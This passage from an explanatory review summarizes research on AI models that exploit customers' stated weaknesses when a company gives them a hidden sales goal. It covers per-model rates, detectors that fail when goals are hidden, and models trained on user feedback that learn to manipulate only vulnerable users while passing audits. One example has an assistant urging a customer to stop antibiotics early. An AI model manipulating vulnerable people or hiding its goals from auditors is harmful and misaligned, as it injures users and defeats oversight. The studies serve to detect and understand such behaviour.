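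The result also depends on the tactics available. If the two tactics were equally effective on average, a correlation of 0.2 would add 0.8 points, because switching to the other tactic would lose nothing on average. If people hardly differed in which tactic worked on them, even a perfect prediction would add almost nothing.

Because r and σ appear in the formula only as a product, a small gain in an experiment could come from a low value of either. The 0.43-point gain in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment could be small because their models predicted individual reactions poorly, or because people reacted to the available arguments in similar ways. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test several tactics on the same people repeatedly.

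### Using a weakness that the user mentions

An assistant doesn't have to infer a weakness if the user mentions it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether assistants on company websites exploit such information. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. One model recommended the refund all 20 times the researchers asked. After they told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

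The researchers wrote 540 such decisions, on subjects from travel to health, and tested 15 models. For each decision, they found which option the model normally recommended and made the other option the company's goal. Every customer mentioned one of four situations: feeling very anxious, being short of money, not understanding the subject or having nobody to ask. In a matched version of the message, the customer said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue.

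The table shows how often replies steered customers towards the company's option:

| Model | No goal | Goal | Goal, told to hide it | Goal, scored on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, combined | 14% | 54% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12% | 67% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2% | 31% | 10% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 16% | 91% | 58% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 8% | 87% | 30% | 88% |
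| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 8% | 88% | 49% | 83% |

The open models came from the Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families. Their individual rates ranged from 46% to 66% when they had a goal and no further instructions. Only GPT-6.1-sol almost always refused to promote the worse option.

Jiang and colleagues also counted replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure, because an assistant can promote an option without exploiting a weakness. They checked whether the goal increased such replies more for vulnerable customers than for their matched opposites. For example, if the goal raises the rate from 3% to 25% for customers who are short of money and from 2% to 14% for those who aren't, the increases are 22 and 12 points, and the targeting effect is the difference, 10 points.

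In the open models, the targeting effect was 10.4 points for lack of money and 6.7 points for anxiety. These effects rose to 15.8 and 11.6 points when the instructions gave the assistant a score for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. The researchers modeled those instructions on Sabour and colleagues' hidden-goal assistants. The models did not target customers who had nobody to ask, and they exploited customers who lacked knowledge less than customers who had it.

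Twelve of the 15 models targeted anxiety or lack of money. The newest Gemini model had effects of 19.4 and 21.6 points. GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite effect for lack of money, at −6.7 points. For example, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

The assistants' tactics varied with the customer's weakness. They offered relief to anxious customers, described costs as savings or investments to customers without much money, and presented themselves as someone to rely on to customers who had nobody to ask. In one reply, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite encouraged a waiter who was short of money to stop taking antibiotics on the fourth day of a ten-day course.

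Jiang and colleagues measured only what assistants wrote to fictional customers, so the targeting effects can't be used to estimate additional sales or harm. Each conversation had only one message and one reply. The study also involved little modeling of individuals, because the assistants reacted to a sentence that placed the customer in a broad group, such as people short of money, and had no record of how that customer made decisions. The study shows that many models will use personal information against a customer when a company gives them a reason to, even though the company's instructions don't mention exploiting weaknesses.

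### Whether an outsider can detect it

The researchers also trained small language models to detect exploitation from the conversation alone, since a customer or regulator can't normally see the company's instructions. The hardest task was distinguishing exploitation from ordinary sales talk. The best detector was right 79% of the time when it read only the reply and 83% when it also read the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models without special training averaged no more than 62%.

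Detection would be harder in use than accuracy on an evenly split test suggests. In a more realistic mix of the open models' replies, about 9% both promoted the company's option and exploited the customer's situation. The best detector found 67% of these, and 65% of the replies it flagged were correct. Out of 1,000 replies, it would correctly flag about 61 of the 91 such replies and wrongly flag about 32 others.

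Detectors missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because a sympathetic reply and an exploitative one use many of the same words. They also did worse on a kind of weakness absent from their training data. This would be a bigger problem for idiosyncratic biases, because an auditor might have no examples of the weakness.

Detectors were better at telling whether a company's goal had caused the assistant to promote an option, but only if the company had not told the assistant to hide that goal. When the goal was hidden, a detector trained on openly stated goals scored the reply with a goal above the one without in only 61% of pairs for the open models and 53% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Two people who classified 50 of these replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding hidden goals to the training data raised the detector's score from 53% to 84%,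 but a company could hide its goal in a way the auditor hadn't anticipated.

### Learning whom to manipulate from user feedback

An assistant may learn to target vulnerable users even if no company gives it a hidden goal. In *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs for user feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models to obtain positive feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

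In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a written instruction supplied the goal. Here, the training rewarded whatever produced good ratings, and the models learned for themselves which users would reward manipulation. But the vulnerable users were simulated and gave the models recognizable clues. Real people's weaknesses may be less obvious, and their feedback less consistent.

Selective manipulation is also easy to miss in an ordinary audit. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The model could then appear safe even if it manipulated every vulnerable user.
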